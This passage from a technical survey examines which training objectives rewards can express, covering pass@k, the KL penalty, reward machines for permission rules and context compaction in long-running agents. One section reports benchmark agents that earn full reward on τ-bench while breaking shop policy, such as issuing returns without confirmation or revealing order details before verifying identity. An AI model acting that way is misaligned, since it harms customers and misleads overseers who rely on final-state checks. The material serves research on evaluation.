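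Objectives that can be any function of the whole distribution of runs are higher in the diagram, and they cover both exceptions. A directly specified ranking of all policies is at the very top and can express everything by definition. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the formalisms at the top in general. They also compare only policies that depend on the current state alone, which matters little for text because the state already contains the history.

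Their appendix offers an argument for stopping at whole-run scores. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, from 1944, concerns preferences between lotteries, here probability distributions over runs. If there are finitely many possible runs, an expected score represents the preferences exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms:

- *Independence*: if Alice prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
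- *Continuity*: if she ranks three lotteries best, middle and worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some mixture is worse.

Any preference between lotteries that whole-run scores can't express breaks an axiom that many people think rationality requires. The threshold task breaks independence, because Alice prefers "always A" to "always B", but once each is mixed half-and-half with A, she no longer cares which she gets. Strict priority breaks continuity, because no gain in helpfulness makes up for even a tiny chance of an unsafe response. Subramani and colleagues think one might "justifiably wonder" whether moving further up the diagram is worthwhile.

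The axioms apply to whatever Alice regards as an outcome, which weakens the argument. If she cares about a set of responses, the set is the outcome, and the score should apply to the set rather than to each response. Suppose she samples two coin tosses from the model and gives a reward of 1 if they differ. A model that says heads with probability $p$ earns $2p(1-p)$ on average, so the fair coin, $p = 0.5$, is now the only optimum. Her preferences over pairs satisfy every axiom. The same approach works for the developer who wants consistent spelling across two prompts, provided that the scorer receives both responses together.

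### At least one success in k tries

A common score for sets of responses is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. It makes sense when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a program's test suite or a proof checker. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

On a single problem, this rises with $p$, so it ranks policies just as the plain success rate does. The difference appears when one model has to serve several problems. Compare a model that always solves the first of two problems and never the second with a model that solves each 45% of the time:

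| Success rates | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | about 0.70 | about 0.91 |

The specialist has the higher mean success rate but does worse once two or more attempts are allowed. Reweighting the two problems can't reproduce the ranking at four attempts. Pass@4 rates success rates of (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, at 0.5. Any expected score that also rates them equally must give (0.5, 0.5) the same value, because its score for (0.5, 0.5) is the midpoint of its scores for the other two. But pass@4 rates (0.5, 0.5) higher, at about 0.94.

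In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) train directly for pass@k. The checker still marks each response right or wrong, but their method changes how those marks become rewards. Suppose the model writes $n$ responses to a problem and $c$ of them are correct. A correct response receives $k/n$. A wrong one receives $k/n$ multiplied by the chance that $k-1$ others, drawn at random from the remaining $n-1$, include a correct response. Walder and Karkhanis prove that these rewards give the correct gradient of pass@k on average.

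Suppose there are eight responses and $k = 4$. If two are correct, the method gives each correct response 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.36, so training still favours the correct ones. If six are correct, any four responses include a success, so all eight receive 0.5 and training no longer favours the correct ones. The gradient of pass@k follows the same pattern, since it is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times the gradient of $p$. For $k = 4$ this factor is about 2.9 when the model solves a problem one time in ten and 0.004 when it solves it nine times in ten, so training shifts towards the problems the model usually fails.

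Walder and Karkhanis tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with two small open models. They report these success rates, in per cent:

| Model and training objective | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained for 1 attempt | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained for 8 attempts | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for 1 attempt | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for 8 attempts | 48.6 | 61.9 |

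When they evaluated models trained with their method at one, two, four or eight attempts, the best model was always the one trained for that number of attempts. A bonus for randomness, the simpler way to encourage variety, achieved only about a quarter of the gain at 16 attempts. Two objectives built from the same right-or-wrong marks therefore produced measurably different models, each better at the objective it was trained on. Training for more attempts lowered the score at one attempt by 1.5 to 2.5 points. They say that lowering $k$ during training can improve scores at both one attempt and several, and that a higher $k$ helps on hard problem sets where ordinary training stalls.

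The choice of $k$ matters because real models don't solve every problem on every attempt. A model that did would be optimal for every $k$. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that can only choose where to centre a bell curve of fixed width. The reward rises up to a threshold and is zero beyond it. The best centre is well below the threshold for one attempt but closer to it for many, because some samples can then go over as long as one lands just below. A policy that could choose its point exactly would go to the threshold for every $k$.

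Standard training methods also optimize something other than the mean success rate, sometimes unintentionally. GRPO, in its original form, divides each response's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For right-or-wrong marks and large groups, that standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average update is therefore $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Another method discards the wrong responses and trains on the same number of correct ones for each problem. Its average update is $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$. The logarithm falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so on the two problems above, the model that solves both 45% of the time would score higher under this objective. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which of two imperfect models scores higher under the training objective.

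### What the KL penalty adds

Someone who thinks expected scores are sufficient in practice has a good reply about the coin. Developers often train with a KL penalty, and the penalty is not linear in the model's probabilities. Let $q$ be the reference model, and let $p^*$ be the distribution of responses Alice wants. Suppose that both give every possible response a positive probability. She can set the reward to

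$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The training objective, reward minus penalty, then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p^*(y)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*).$$

The reference model cancels out. The KL distance is zero when $\pi$ equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise, so Alice's distribution is the unique optimum. If the reference model says heads 80% of the time, a reward of about $-0.47\beta$ for heads and $0.92\beta$ for tails makes the fair coin the only optimal policy. Any full-support distribution can be made optimal in this way, which is far more than an expected score alone allows.

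The reward achieves this only with a particular reference model. If the reference model were already fair, the same reward would push the model towards tails. Alice also has to know the probability she wants for every response, which is feasible for a coin but not for essays. And if she sets $\beta$ to zero, as some recent work does, the objective is linear again and the fair coin can at best tie with other policies.

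Choosing $p^*$ also fixes the ranking of every other policy, by its KL distance from $p^*$. Suppose there are three responses: A and B, which Alice wants equally often, and C, which is harmful. The reward must be finite, so she gives C a target probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between A and B. One imperfect model always answers A. Another answers A and B 45% of the time each and C the remaining 10%. Their distances from $p^*$ are about 0.69 and 0.37, so the second ranks higher, though Alice would surely prefer the first. She can reverse this ranking by making the target for C much smaller, but she can't choose the optimum and the ranking of imperfect models separately.

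### Preferences that go in a circle

All the objectives so far at least put policies in a consistent order. Group preferences may not. Suppose three judges rank three responses:

- the first judge prefers A to B and B to C;
- the second prefers B to C and C to A;
- the third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can agree with the majority on all three pairs, because it would need $R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A)$. The usual preference model, fitted to these comparisons, gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts that the majority's choice in each pair wins 50% of the time, when the true figure is two thirds. None of the seventeen formalisms can represent the majority's preferences either, because Subramani and colleagues define each one to yield a consistent ranking.

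Each judge's ranking is consistent, and the circle comes from majority voting, which ignores how strongly each judge feels. If the judges gave numerical scores and Alice averaged them, there would be no circle. Skalse and Abate note that their Theorem 1 resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A defender of scalar rewards can therefore argue that a circle is a defect in how the developer collected opinions. But the developer often has only comparisons, and the weighted sum requires someone to decide how much each judge counts.

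Another reply, called Nash learning from human feedback, gives up the fixed score and treats training as a game. Two policies each submit a response, a judge picks the better one, and each policy is trained to win as often as possible. In the example, "always A" loses two times in three to "always C", which loses equally often to "always B". A policy that chooses each response a third of the time wins half its contests against any opponent, counting a meeting of identical responses as half a win. It is the only policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

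Against a fixed opponent, the chance of winning is an ordinary expected score, and linearity applies as before. If the opponent plays the even mixture, all three responses win half the time, so every policy does equally well. The mixture is special only because the opponent can respond to a departure from it. The game gives a policy to aim for but doesn't rank the others, and "always A", "always B" and "always C" still beat one another in a cycle.

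### Best behaviour or full ranking

A reward can express a task by making the right behaviour optimal or, in a stronger sense, by ranking all behaviours correctly. The KL construction and the game succeed only in the weaker sense. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking, as do Subramani and colleagues, who add that a ranking contains strictly more information than a division into acceptable and unacceptable policies, so it reveals every difference in expressive power that the division does.

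That makes the full ranking a sensitive way to compare formalisms, but it is too strict as a test of whether a reward is good enough to train with. There are infinitely many sampling policies, and a single misordered pair makes a task inexpressible, however small the difference between the two policies and however unlikely training is to produce either. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by approximating such a task with a single reward, which is what a developer would want to know.

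Judging a reward only by which policies are optimal under it is too lenient. In the pass@k experiments, a perfect solver is optimal under every version of the objective, yet training on different versions produced different models. Training starts from a pretrained network and changes it gradually, so the reward needs to compare correctly the policies that training can reach from there. A developer can check some of these comparisons directly. Ten saved models from a training run make 45 pairs, and people can judge which model in each pair behaves better overall, reading enough responses from each to see variety and failure rates. If the average score disagrees with their judgments on many pairs, the reward is failing on the policies where training uses it, whether or not this failure follows from a theorem.

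## The view that agents acting over many turns bring the limit back

A model that answers a question writes everything after the prompt itself, but an agent also reads replies to its messages and the output of tools it calls, such as database queries or shell commands. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, the agent talks to a customer played by a second language model and uses tools to look up and change orders or flight bookings in a database. Neither can see the database directly. The database tools are deterministic, but the customer's replies are random because a language model samples them. In the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the customer also has tools and can change the environment they share. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which only the party that calls a tool sees what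 it returns. The environment can therefore change in ways that never appear in the agent's transcript.

The argument that a score for the whole text is Markov still holds with outside text and randomness. After a tool call, the tool's output determines the next branch of the tree, but still only one path leads to each transcript. Alice can score the finished transcript however she likes without knowing how the tools behave.

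Randomness in the environment makes the sizes of the scores more important. An agent may have to choose between booking a seat for a sure score of 5 and joining a waiting list that gives an even chance of 11 or 0. Unlike a model writing a single response, the agent can't get 11 every time, so taking the square root of each score changes which choice is best. Alice has to decide which she prefers, but she can express either preference.

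The hidden environment causes more trouble because "state" can now mean two things. In single-turn text, the state is the text so far, and the reward can depend on nothing else. An agent has both a transcript and an environment state, and neither determines the other. Different transcripts can leave the same files on a disk, and the same transcript can go with different files if a command fails without reporting an error. Whether the Markov limit comes back depends on whether the reward is based on the transcript or the environment state.

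### What published formulations let the reward read

Several papers on training agents use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent's actions change the environment's true state but the agent receives only observations of that state. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as $r(u, s)$, a function of the instruction $u$ and the environment state $s$. In the next paragraph, it writes the reward at the end of a run as $r(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the entire run. Unless the state records the order of events, only the second definition allows the reward to depend on that order. The two definitions agree only when a run's score depends solely on its final state. In the paper's sample code, the environment returns a score after every action and the training program keeps the latest one, so each environment's scoring program determines whether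 the reward depends on more than the final state.

In both *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025), the reward also depends on the current action. Wang and Ammanabrolu illustrate the process with a text adventure in which the agent writes "go south", reads that it is in front of a garden, and receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ based on the game's hidden state and the command. The training program assigns this reward to the message's last token, as in single-turn training. The policy takes the whole history as input but the reward doesn't, so the agent's history can include an action that the reward cannot take into account.

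*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as every earlier message and tool output plus the latest input, with no separate hidden state. The action is the model's whole reply. Li and colleagues prefer this turn-level process to the token-level one because it makes the critic easier to train. In the token-level process, each step within a reply adds one token, but a whole block of tool output arrives at once between replies. They argue that this mixture makes the critic's estimates less accurate. Moving from tokens to turns doesn't change expressivity, since both versions keep the full history and any reward for a reply can go on its last token.

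*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also defines the state as the agent's full context. The agents fix software bugs, and the paper defines the reward as a function of the final context that equals 1 or 0. In practice, the reward depends on whether the repaired code passes its unit tests, not on the transcript that led to the code. The reward can be treated as a function of the transcript only if the transcript and the starting code together determine the final code.

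| Formulation | What the reward can depend on | What it can't depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, $r(u,s)$ | The instruction and the environment state | Earlier events that left no trace in the environment |
| Djuhera and colleagues; Wang and Ammanabrolu | The environment state and the current action | Earlier events that left no trace in the environment |
| Li and colleagues | Everything in the transcript so far, including its order | Facts about the environment that the transcript doesn't reveal |
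| Huang and colleagues, as defined | Everything in the finished transcript | Facts about the environment that the transcript doesn't reveal |
| Huang and colleagues, as computed by unit tests | How the final code behaves under the tests | How the agent arrived at the code |

### Asking before deleting

Suppose a user wants an old file deleted, the agent must ask permission first, and the user always agrees. The environment state is whether the file exists. Alice ranks asking and then deleting highest, leaving the file alone second, and deleting it without permission last, even if the agent asks afterwards.

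A checker that reads only the final environment state must give the same score to an agent that asked before deleting a file and one that asked afterwards, because the file is gone in both cases.

Giving a reward for each turn works slightly better. Let $a$ be the reward for asking while the file is present, $a'$ the reward for asking once it is gone, and $d$ the reward for deleting it. Let $p$ be the reward for finishing with the file present, and $g$ the reward for finishing with it gone.

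| Run | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Ask, delete, finish | $a + d + g$ |
| Delete, ask, finish | $d + a' + g$ |
| Ask, finish | $a + p$ |
| Delete, finish | $d + g$ |
| Finish | $p$ |

By setting $a$ above $a'$, Alice can rank asking first above asking afterwards. But she also wants deletion to be better than leaving the file once the user has agreed, so $a + d + g$ must exceed $a + p$, which means that $d + g > p$. And she wants deletion without permission to be worse than leaving the file, so $d + g < p$. No choice of numbers satisfies both. Discounting doesn't help, because it changes both comparisons in the same way. (This example is a derivation in the spirit of Abel and colleagues, not one of their published cases.)

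Asking for permission doesn't change the files. The agent is therefore in the same state before and after it receives permission, so deletion must earn the same reward in both cases. The XOR example had the same problem because the state "position two" didn't include which token came first.

An environment that records permissions wouldn't have this problem. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide the environment state into a lasting part, such as the database, and a session part, which includes whether the user has logged in. A reward that depends on the session part can penalise an agent for acting before the user logs in, which a reward based only on the database usually can't do.

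### What final-state checks miss in practice

The reward in τ-bench is 1 if the final database is identical to a target database and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. Otherwise it is 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can earn the full reward without truly succeeding. In their example, which closely resembles the one about the file, an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy but produces the correct database.

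Actions that only read information are even harder to catch. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run in which a customer asks to return a camera, and the agent looks up the order and reveals its details before verifying her identity. Looking up an order doesn't change the database, so comparing final databases can't detect the mistake. Nor can it detect a change that the agent makes and later reverses.

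Cao and colleagues tried to measure how often successful runs hide problems of this kind. They had GPT-5 read the complete transcripts of three models on τ-bench, along with the policy and the correct solution. It judged that 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. These figures rely on a language model's judgment, and they cover much more than the order of events, including false statements about policy and questions the agent never answered. They support the claim that agents often leave the database correct despite faulty conduct, but they don't show how many of the violations concern order.

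The violations also differ in importance. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and received the full reward. But it broke a rule against writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and it didn't check that the cancellations had gone through. Breaking the message rule matters little here. Skipping the check could matter a lot, because a tool call can fail silently. However, the check came from a plan that the evaluation software generated, not from an explicit airline rule.

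Designers have good reasons to use final-state checks anyway. A customer can phrase a request in many ways, and an agent can gather the information in many orders. By comparing databases, designers can accept all of these routes without listing them. Yao and colleagues also wanted an evaluation that was fast and didn't depend on subjective judgment. *A Matter of TASTE* notes that a single check of the end state overlooks efficiency and interaction quality, but still uses one for simplicity and comparability. A reward that ignores the route also matches what Alice wants when she doesn't care how the agent reached the result.

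### A machine that remembers permission

When she does care, she can add the missing memory herself, for example with a reward machine, the event-tracking automaton that Subramani and colleagues compared with other formalisms. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) presents these machines as an answer to this limit. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule $\delta$ for moving between states and a rule $\rho$ for assigning rewards. It also needs a *labelling function* $L$, which turns what happens in the environment into events that the machine tracks.

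For the file, four machine states are enough. The machine starts in "no permission".

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | Agent asks | Permission | 0 |
| No permission | Agent deletes the file | Violation | −1 |
| Permission | Agent deletes the file | Done | 1 |

In every other case the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. Asking and then deleting therefore earns 1, deleting without asking first earns −1 even if the agent asks afterwards, and leaving the file alone earns 0. No reward that depends only on files and actions could produce this ranking. Asking repeatedly earns nothing extra, so the agent has no incentive to pester the user.

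To see that this reward is Markov, write $s_t$ for the environment state, $u_t$ for the machine state and $a_t$ for the action at turn $t$. The event is $L(s_t, a_t)$, and the machine then gives

$$r_t = \rho\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t)\big), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

The reward depends only on the pair $(s_t, u_t)$ and the current action. The next pair also depends only on these, because the environment produces $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the machine produces $u_{t+1}$ from $u_t$ and the event. If Alice treats the pair as the state, she has an ordinary Markov reward. "File present, no permission" and "file present, permission" are now separate states, so deletion can earn −1 in the first and 1 in the second. Dewidar and Umili (2025) state more generally in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* that the pair of environment state and machine state is Markov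 for any task a reward machine expresses.

Temporal logic offers a more compact way to write such rules. The condition on the file is

$$(\neg\,\text{delete}\;\; U\;\; \text{ask})\;\lor\; G\,\neg\,\text{delete},$$

where $U$ means "until" and $G$ means "always". In words, the agent doesn't delete until it has asked, or it never deletes at all. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) explain in *DeepDFA* that software can translate any formula of this kind into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences of events satisfying it. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though it is often small in practice. Memory can still become expensive. If ten files each need their own permission, a single machine has to distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of permissions, although ten small machines running side by side would do the same job.

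The labelling function is harder to build than the machine. If the user may refuse, the machine should move to "permission" only when the user agrees, so the labelling function has to interpret the reply. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I tidy up the old logs?" and the user answers "Sure, but keep anything from March". The labelling function has to decide whether this permits deleting a particular file. If it decides wrongly, the machine can produce the wrong result even though it applies its rules exactly.

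### Reading the whole transcript

A defender of whole-response scoring can reply that the reward machine is unnecessary. A grader that reads the full transcript can check whether the request came before the deletion and score the run accordingly. If the labels come from the transcript, the machine's state is a function of the transcript, so the grader could give any reward that the machine can. This agrees with Subramani and colleagues' finding that scores for whole runs can express everything reward machines can.

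The reply is right about expressivity. Acting over many turns brings the limit back only if the designer defines the reward on a state that leaves out something the task depends on. Li and colleagues' formulation can express the file task without any change. Wang and Ammanabrolu's can too, if the environment state records permission.

Reward machines also give the policy information about past events, which language-model agents mostly don't need from them. In classical control, the policy's input is often only the current situation, such as a robot's position, which doesn't show whether the robot has already picked up the key. Designers add the machine's state to the input so that the policy can act on that history. A language-model agent can read its own history, at least until context compaction shortens it.

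But keeping the whole history in the formulation doesn't help if the program that computes the reward ignores it. Huang and colleagues point out that unit tests give the same result to an agent that works cleanly and to one that repeats the same tool call or introduces bugs and then fixes them. They kept the tests but changed how they collected training data. At each turn their agent proposes several actions, and a second model reads the history and picks the best one according to four weighted criteria, including how well the agent follows a prescribed workflow. A variant compares stretches of several turns instead of single actions. They then train the agent to imitate only the runs that pass the tests at the end. They report that this produced a more accurate agent than selecting runs by the tests alone, with 500 runs for each method. So Alice's preferences about procedure can influence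 training through the choice of examples, even though the final reward doesn't reflect them.

A grader that reads only the transcript can also miss violations. A shop's policy in τ-bench requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Kamath and colleagues observe that the details of an order may not appear in the agent's tool history, so their software queries the database to check this rule. A grader that reads both the transcript and the environment can enforce the refund rule and the file rule. For long transcripts, the grader will usually be another language model, so whether it notices a violation depends on its accuracy, not on what a reward can express.

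### Automata for control tasks and for language-model agents

Most recent work on automata and temporal logic as rewards concerns control and navigation, not language-model agents. Dewidar and Umili test their method on agents that must visit items on a map in a given order. Umili and colleagues use sequences of images and a game-like world in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. In *RLAF* (2025), an agent collects items such as wood and a key. It receives a reward of 5 for each subgoal it completes in the right order and loses 1 for each it attempts too early. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) gives the example of a machine that gives a reward of 1 after an agent reaches three coloured objects in a fixed order.

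In this literature, language models are mainly used to write the rules. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models to write reward machines, which are then used to train other agents. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to translate instructions for drones into temporal logic. The logic is the model's output, and the reward measures features of that output, such as valid syntax and similarity to a reference formula.

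Other projects use temporal rules to check the behaviour of language-model agents. In *LogicGuard* (2025), a critic uses temporal logic to assess the trajectories of embodied agents. Software by Sharma and colleagues extracts ordering rules and forbidden sequences of tool calls from an agent's instructions, then has language-model judges check finished transcripts against them. None of these works trains a language-model agent on a reward computed by an automaton. One likely reason is that a model that already reads its history gains less from the automaton's memory than a robot does, and the labelling function is harder to write for conversation than for positions on a map.

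Kamath and colleagues enforce rules while the agent is running. A developer writes the rules, for example that an identity check must succeed before any order lookup. Their system, Agent-C, records the agent's tool calls and uses a logic solver to test each proposed call against the rules. If a call would break one, the system makes the model generate another. On τ-bench, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The method guarantees perfect compliance only with rules that someone has formalised.

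Enforcing the rule in the tool also lets Alice check it from the final state. If the delete tool works only after the user has agreed, every run that ends with the file gone must have included permission first. A checker that reads only the files is then enough for this rule, because the tool, unlike the reward, keeps track of whether the user has agreed. But the agent may learn only that deleting early fails, not that it should ask, so the tool would need the same block after training.

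## Whether the agent still has its whole history in context

When the state is the full text, only one path leads to each state, so a reward can depend on anything that happened on the way. The agent can also use everything it has done to choose its next action. In a run that lasts for hours or days, the agent usually has only part of its history in context when it chooses, although the developer's log may still contain the whole run, and Alice can score it as she likes.

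### How long-running agents lose their history

A language model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once, and an agent's tool outputs, error messages and abandoned attempts fill it quickly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the usual remedy, context compaction. When the history nears the limit, the software around the model prompts it to summarise its progress, then starts a new context with that summary in place of the older messages.

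There are other ways to shorten the history. In MemAgent, the model keeps a fixed-length memory while it reads a long input. In Context-Folding, an agent branches off to do a subtask, and when the subtask is finished, a summary replaces the steps of that branch. Some agents write notes to a file, or split a job into sessions that each start from the previous session's notes.

Write $C(H)$ for what remains of a history $H$ after any of these steps. *KVMem* (2026) points out that because compaction loses information, two different histories can have the same compacted form:

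$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

If the right next action depends on how $H_1$ and $H_2$ differ, the model can't reliably choose correctly after both, because it receives the same input each time. A grader with the full log can still tell $H_1$ from $H_2$.

### Sending an invoice exactly once

Suppose an agent handles an order over several days and must send the customer exactly one invoice. Alice's grader reads the complete log and gives 1 if the agent sent exactly one invoice and 0 otherwise. Twice during the job, the agent starts from the same summary: "The goods have shipped. The customer needs an invoice." The summary doesn't record whether the agent has already sent it, and the agent has no other way to find out.

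A deterministic rule must do the same thing both times. If it sends the invoice, the customer gets two, and if it doesn't, the customer gets none. An agent that sends it with probability $p$ each time succeeds if it sends on one occasion and not on the other, which has probability

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the agent succeeds half the time. If it meets the summary three times, its best chance is 4/9, and with more meetings the figure falls towards $1/e$, about 0.37. (This is a derivation, not a published case.)

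The grader ranks every run as Alice wants, so it isn't the cause of the failures. An agent that saw the full history could send the invoice on the first occasion and not on the second, and succeed every time. If the agent sees only the summary, no change to the reward can raise its success rate above one half. Different wording in the two summaries doesn't help either if the wording varies at random, regardless of whether the invoice was sent.

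The agent needs to know whether it has already sent the invoice. The summary could record this, or the agent could check its outbox. Alice could also put the state of a reward machine into the prompt, since that state may be the only record left after compaction. A searchable copy of the old transcript also works, provided the agent realises there is something to look up.

The grader can lose information in the same way. If it reads only the compacted transcript, it may be unable to tell one invoice from two, and then the reward can't express the task either.

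### Training agents to write their own summaries

In most early systems, compaction was something the software did to a finished model. Several recent methods make it part of training. *ReSum* (2025) cuts each run into segments wherever a summary occurs and gives every segment of the run the same learning signal. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, also train the model on the summaries it writes, and they use the method in the training of GLM-5.2, a large open model. It works as follows:

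1. The agent works normally until fewer than about 10,000 tokens of its context remain.
2. The training software asks the model for a summary that covers the goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and plausible next steps.
3. The agent continues from a new context that contains the system prompt, the summary and its last two turns. The user's original request survives only as far as the summary repeats it.
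4. After at most three compactions, the run ends and receives one score for whether the agent completed the task.
5. The algorithm uses this score to adjust all the tokens the model wrote, including those in the summaries.

The policy therefore sees a summary and two recent turns, but its score depends on whether it completed the task. Li and colleagues don't reward good summaries separately, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details the agent will need.

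They show how much these details matter by keeping the acting model the same and changing only the model that writes the summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the success rate was 49.0% with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best. Some of the gain may come from better advice, since a stronger summariser can suggest a next step as well as preserve facts.

Their main results for GLM-4.5-Air, in per cent, include Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

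| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, compaction at test time | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| With compaction, but no training on the summaries | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction and training on the summaries | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| 160,000-token context, no compaction in training or testing | 64.0 | 22.1 |

Training on the summaries also made them longer, whereas they became shorter without that training. This fits the invoice example: if recording a fact raises the chance of success later, training on a final score can lead the model to record it. But the score is a noisy signal, because an agent whose summary omits the invoice still succeeds half the time, and one with a good summary can fail for unrelated reasons.

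Training can also become unstable, because the same model writes the summaries and acts on them. *FoldAct* (2025) describes how poor summaries omit critical information and lower rewards, and how training on those rewards then makes the model and its next summaries worse. One of its remedies penalises differences between what the model does with the summary and what it would do with the full history.

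Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, turn the same comparison into a training signal for the summary itself. After compaction, their agent sees the task instructions, the summary and its last step. It then continues working, and the run receives 1 for success or 0 for failure. Afterwards, the training program goes back over the tokens that the agent wrote after the summary. At each one, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token given the summary with its probabilities given the original history, and adds up the differences:

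$$D = \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \text{summary}, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \text{history}, y_{<j})\big).$$

Here $y_{<j}$ is everything since the last compaction before token $j$. A summary with a large $D$ has changed the agent's behaviour, so training makes summaries like it less likely. The comparison also makes an action token more likely if the model would have given it a higher probability with the full history.

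For the invoice, suppose that the model with the full history puts 99% probability on the right choice, while the model with the summary splits evenly between sending and not sending. The difference is about 1.6, whereas it would be zero if the summary led to the same 99%. The summary is penalised even when the agent guesses correctly and earns the full reward. The method depends on the model acting well when it has its history. If that model would send a second invoice anyway, a summary that leads to the same mistake is not penalised.

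Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Compared with training on the final reward alone, it raised success from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained and tested with 128,000 tokens and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%. The gap on BrowseComp-Plus is within evaluation noise, but the agent with its full history did clearly better on SWE-bench Verified.

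This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose compacting agent beat the agent with a long context. But the two comparisons use different models and training algorithms, and they allow different amounts of work. In one, the compacting agent's four contexts of 32,000 tokens equal the uncompacted agent's 128,000 in total, while in the other, four contexts of 80,000 tokens give it twice the uncompacted GLM agent's 160,000. The evidence slightly favours keeping the history when both agents have the same total number of tokens, and compaction helps when it lets the agent work for longer.

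### The case for forgetting the history

Agents can lose history because their context is limited, but Yuan and Xie (2026) argue in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that history is itself an obstacle. They observe that classical reinforcement learning discovered new strategies in games such as Go, while reinforcement learning for language models mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. They blame the use of an ever-growing list of past actions as the state, and propose a compact state that contains only what the model needs for future decisions.

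Yuan and Xie's first test is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions. The correct action moves the agent to the next position, while the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until the lock opens, so it does best by learning the ten correct actions. They trained two small neural networks with the same algorithm. The network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one that received the list of all previous actions hadn't opened the lock after 800,000.

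Both networks had the same reward, and the position can be worked out from the list of actions. But the first network has only ten different inputs to learn about, while the second can receive $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different histories after just ten actions. It has to learn that many of these lead to the same position.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle: Sudoku; Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; and Futoshiki, a number grid with "greater than" signs between some of the cells. The model had to make one move at a time and received a reward of 1 if it solved the puzzle. One version saw the starting board and the list of moves so far. Another saw only the current board. The real game supplied the board during training, and at test time a second language model predicted it after each move. A third version saw the current board together with all the earlier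 boards and moves. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Current board, earlier boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

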